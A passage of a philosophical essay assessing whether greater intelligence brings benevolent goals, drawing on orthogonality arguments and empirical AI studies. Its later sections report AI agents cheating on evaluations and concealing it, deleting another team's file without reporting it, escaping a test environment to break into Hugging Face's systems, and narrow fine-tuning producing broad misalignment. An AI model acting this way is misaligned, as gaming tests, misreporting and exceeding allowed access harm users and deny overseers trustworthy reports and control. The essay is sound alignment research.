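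If Schoon was right, much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In a slow takeoff, developers can build a fairly capable system, see how it behaves and correct its goals before building the next one. Early theory about Friendliness might even be a waste of effort, because nobody yet knows what the system will look like. A hard takeoff leaves no time for such corrections, so the work on goals has to come first. Goertzel, whom Hibbard quotes, thought this division was the key to the whole argument. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, between the two, and did not find that very reassuring.

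Yudkowsky thought that AI designers should prepare for a very rapid rise in intelligence even if it was uncertain. In *Re: \`friendly AI' research* (October 2000), he wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI growing slowly more intelligent within a human economy. He hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to persuade him to "overdesign" for a rapid rise. The case for overdesigning is that omitting a necessary precaution might be catastrophic, while an unnecessary one wastes only some time and money.

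But time matters if other people are building AGI too. Shane Legg, who had helped Voss with his 2002 essay, commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would be unlikely to win. He also thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless you know that the result will be good. Both points seem right, which makes the problem harder, because a careful team may lose to a careless one but would gain nothing by giving up its caution.

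Hibbard could be fairly relaxed because he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and a sharp rise in intelligence, which he thought would give governments time to regulate. Voss expects a takeoff of a few months, so his position depends more than Hibbard's on benevolence coming from the machine's own reasoning.

### Goertzel's different objection

Schoon grouped Goertzel with Voss, but what survives of their views suggests that they disagreed with Yudkowsky for different reasons. In his 2002 essay, Goertzel pointed out that human cultures have very different moral codes even though all humans share the same biology. He concluded that it would be "bizarre and foolish" to expect an AGI not to have a very different moral system too. This objection also applies to Voss. He could reply that cultures disagree because people reason badly, but he would then have to show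 that better reasoning makes them agree.

Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky about which values would last. Goertzel believed that minds naturally rank abstract values above concrete ones. He considered being good to humans a fairly concrete value, so he thought an AGI with that as its top goal would probably discard it while rewriting itself. He preferred to build in abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful. The system would get something like pleasure from satisfying them. Its teachers would then train it to value life and happiness, which a young AGI wouldn't yet understand.

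Goertzel offered this as speculation and did not guarantee it would work. The difficulty is that the values he thought most likely to last have the least to do with people. He himself feared that a system might reach superhuman intelligence in mathematics and weather analysis without learning to tell whether a person was happy.

Goertzel remained a critic of the institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he said he could find no clear written argument that an AGI without a provably friendly design would probably destroy humanity, so he assembled one himself. It assumed a hard takeoff and that most possible minds would not keep humans around. He thought the reasoning made sense but rejected the premises. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* quotes him as saying that the odds for a random mind are irrelevant because nobody is proposing to build one.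 This is a fair reply to an argument about random minds, but it depends on what the builders do rather than on what the machine works out for itself.

Goertzel came closest to Voss in a later conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue*. He said that separating goals from intelligence was very useful and that he did so in his own AGI work. But he felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, however cleverly a machine pursued it. He wanted an account of intelligence that would explain why, but admitted he had only an intuition.

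## Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

The theory of intelligence that Goertzel wanted can't exist if the orthogonality thesis is right and "intelligence" means skill at getting what one wants.

### What the thesis says

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He claims only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Voss's 2002 definition, the ability to achieve goals, is very close to Bostrom's, so Voss can't easily object to how Bostrom uses the word.

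Voss could object that his claim is about rationality, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out. Some philosophers think a fully rational person must want certain things. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

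Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is literally false. A machine that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay highly intelligent, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't unworkably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence. He makes a weaker claim about machines that people could actually build, which is that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what their goals could be.

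One of his arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects it to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to own as much tin as possible. The second machine queries the oracle about what each of its options would lead to, and picks whichever yields the most tin. Together, the two machines pursue tin with superhuman intelligence. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why the oracle can't exist, or why it would stop giving accurate answers when the questioner's goal is bad.

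Voss can't easily deny that a very capable system can have bad goals, because he fears obedient tools, and a bad person using such a tool already forms a system of that kind. Armstrong just moves the person's role, supplying the goals, into software.

### From possible to likely

Voss can grant all of this, because he claims only a tendency. Someone can accept that a brilliant and cruel machine could exist and still expect never to encounter one. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who worry about AI for going from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the assumption that it is likely, or even certain.

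To show that bad goals are likely, Voss's critics need a premise about how people will build AGI. They might say that training often leaves a machine with goals slightly different from the intended ones, and that developers often fail to notice. Better engineering methods could make this claim false.

Voss also has to assume that better reasoning moves a machine's final goals towards benevolence, whatever those goals were at first. If nine developers in ten produce kind machines by working carefully, his claim is that the tenth developer's machine will get kinder as it gets more intelligent.

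Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that intelligence brings good goals with it. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop them from changing. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a summary for general readers, Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you stopped wanting that, you might join the other side, which would be bad from your present point of view.

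But Bostrom allows exceptions, and one of them supports Voss. A machine may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its word. It could therefore rewrite itself to value keeping its promises for their own sake, and let other people check that it had done so. The machine would have reasoned from self-interest to honesty, which fits Voss's view that honesty is a by-product of rationality. This only works if people can read the machine's goals reliably, and the machine has a reason to make the change only while it needs partners. The change would also make the machine want to keep its promises without necessarily making it care about people.

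### Moral facts that motivate

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it. Together they give an argument for convergence. If people can know moral truths, a superintelligence will know them too, and so will be motivated to do what is right.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024) credits this argument to Olle Häggström. The argument's premises have considerable support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. But Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who accept both may be fairly small.

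Bostrom answers that orthogonality could hold even if both views are true. A machine might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack a faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully. Voss can reasonably reply that he defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, so a machine that could never learn ethics would be less general than he has in mind. Bostrom also points out that a machine could have some other desire strong enough to override the rest. This is harder for Voss to answer, because many people sincerely believe they should give more to charity and feel some pull to do it, yet spend the money on a better car.

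Dung objects that internalism is a claim about what should count as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what an intelligent mind will do. A machine might say that killing is wrong, write an excellent ethics paper explaining why, and then kill everyone to make paperclips. A strict internalist can accept that such a machine is possible. She can say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong and used the words without fully meaning them, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

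Such a machine may be less intelligent to the extent that it has missed an important truth, as a moral realist might insist. But missing that truth needn't make it any worse at predicting what people will say or do, including what they will say about ethics. Its makers might never notice the gap, and it would have no reason, given its own goals, to correct it.

Voss could easily accept moral realism, since Rand also held that ethics is objective. But her realism doesn't give an AGI a motive to act morally, because it makes moral requirements depend on choosing to live, and Voss doubts that an AGI will want life for its own sake.

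### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

Another argument for convergence doesn't depend on internalism. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond properly to evidence and to what matters morally may depend on each other. If he is right, a system that learned to solve problems in general would normally acquire moral sensitivity too, and it would be hard to remove that sensitivity without damaging the system's other abilities. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon similarly argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider its goals, since people can.

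This fits Voss's claim better, because both concern what is likely. Dung concedes that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if a superintelligence were very likely to be moral. He replies that understanding morality isn't the same as caring about it. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips could know exactly what it morally ought to do and be able to reconsider its goal, but changing the goal would usually mean fewer paperclips.

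The reply works well against Müller and Cannon, but less well against Railton. Dung's machine has a fixed goal before it starts reasoning about ethics, whereas Railton is describing what a mind comes to care about while it is still learning. Dung responds by citing reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results and not others. Developers can use it to make a system very good at raising almost any game score they choose. Some systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game properly, and greater skill didn't stop them from pursuing points.

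A video game is much simpler than the world, though. Dung leaves open whether developers could use an equally wide range of rewards to train a machine to solve a wide range of real-world problems. If they couldn't, general intelligence would place some limits on a machine's goals, and Voss might be partly right. He would still have to show that the goals within those limits are kind.

Railton's evidence also raises a doubt about Voss's plans. Psychopaths can reason about other people's feelings, but they feel little empathy. Voss wants an AGI that recognises love and distress without feeling either itself. If moral learning depends on such feelings, leaving them out would remove part of what makes it work.

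### Petersen on learning what to want

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from the practical difficulty that nobody can write out a complex goal in full. Even a machine that makes paperclips would need to know whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. It would have to learn the answers, and so learn what its final goal is.

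Petersen proposes that a machine could learn its final goals by adjusting its vague goals and its beliefs until they fit together, treating none of them as fixed. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want. The proposal addresses an apparent difficulty with learning final goals. A machine can learn a means by checking whether it serves a goal, but if it checks its final goal against some further standard, then that standard was already its real final goal.

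Coherence alone isn't ethics. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He therefore adds an argument about identity, which runs as follows:

1. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so an intelligent machine will see no sharp line between its future self and its other successors.
2. To plan coherently, it must aim for those successors to carry on its goals.
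3. It is itself a successor of its designers, so their goals bear on what its own goal is.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either.
5. The machine will therefore look for a goal that fits best with everyone's, and Petersen thinks that reasoning of this kind plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Petersen's starting point has held up well, since developers now train their models to behave in certain ways instead of writing out a complete goal. The later steps of his argument are doubtful. Even if there is no sharp line between a machine's successors and strangers, the machine could give great weight to its immediate successors and almost none to strangers. It could also learn exactly what its designers wanted without adopting their goals.

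Voss would probably like the first half of this argument, because his theory of concepts is largely about how a mind fills in vague boundaries to suit the situation, and Petersen's machine does this with "paperclip". The second half is harder to combine with Rand's egoism, but Voss starts from human flourishing in general, so he might accept some of it. But he would presumably want the machine to give a thief's goals less weight than the victim's, and it isn't obvious that coherence alone would make it do so.

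Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also allows that a machine with a very simple goal, such as making clips to one exact specification, might have nothing to learn about its goal and would then be as dangerous as Bostrom fears. His estimate is high enough to affect decisions about safety research, but it doesn't support the claim that rational machines *tend* to be good.

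### Values in more capable models

A good test of Voss's premise would be to take several machines with the same goals, make some of them better at reasoning, and see whether their goals improved. Studies of existing AI systems only approximate this, because companies change a model's abilities and its training in good behaviour at the same time. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable current models tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without it don't show the same alignment.

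Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether each model's choices fitted a single scale of value. The more capable models were more consistent, and their values were more alike. But some of those values were bad. The choices of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. Companies train their models on much of the same text, which might make the models' values similar regardless of how well the models reason.

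Further training can make a capable model behave badly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for computer code with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to a set of selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

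The comparison with the security class suggests that the model learned something about the intention behind the code, which requires a fairly sophisticated understanding of the situation. GPT-4o had also learned a great deal about ethics, but narrow training still changed its behavior. Voss could fairly say that it answered without much deliberation and that newer models reason far better. The experiment does show that a model can keep its knowledge of ethics while its behavior gets much worse.

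### Cheating on tasks

In 2026 several groups measured how often AI agents cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability tests. Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the institute examined on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

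In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, tested whether telling models not to cheat would work. Each of 22 models attempted 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions, and auditors reviewed all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of failure reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Under the harshest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when warnings were added.

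Given the drop, much of the cheating under the ordinary instructions may have come from models that didn't know a shortcut was off limits, which is a failure of the contextual judgement that Voss expects from an AGI. That explanation is less plausible for the runs in which models kept cheating after an explicit ban.

The security company Gray Swan found very large differences in how often models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent whose job was to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

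OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

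Some of the most advanced models are also among the most honest in this test, which someone sympathetic to Voss could cite as support. But companies that build very capable models may also work harder to stop them cheating, and we can't tell from a ranking of finished products whether capability or the companies' efforts made the models more honest. A low cheating score also doesn't show that a model cares about anyone. It may have learned that cheating brings no benefit, or that it is likely to get caught.

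The high scores don't show malevolence either, since an agent that deletes another team's file is probably just trying to finish its task. This is closer to the indifference that worried Yudkowsky, and it can still do damage. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

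Voss could dismiss all these results, good and bad, on the grounds that language models are not the conceptual reasoners he had in mind. But then he couldn't cite the good behaviour of GPT-6.2 Astra as evidence for his claim. He would also need to say in advance what sort of system would be a fair test, since otherwise he could excuse any machine that behaved badly by saying it hadn't really been reasoning.

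### Why people find the claim plausible

Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In one study, 695 people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. The description said that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when experts had rated them highly intelligent.

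In later studies the researchers told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to have more moral competence, but participants also expected it to have more moral motivation. When they read about a breakthrough that made Tom or OmegaAI much more intelligent, they expected a gain in moral motivation about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom (1.07 standard deviations against 0.56).

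These results don't bear on whether Voss is right, since a popular belief can be true. They may help explain why the convergence claim seems natural to people who have never read Rand. In one of the pilot studies, though, people who read an optimistic forecast of AI's future intelligence expected AI to be more moral and trustworthy but also more dangerous.
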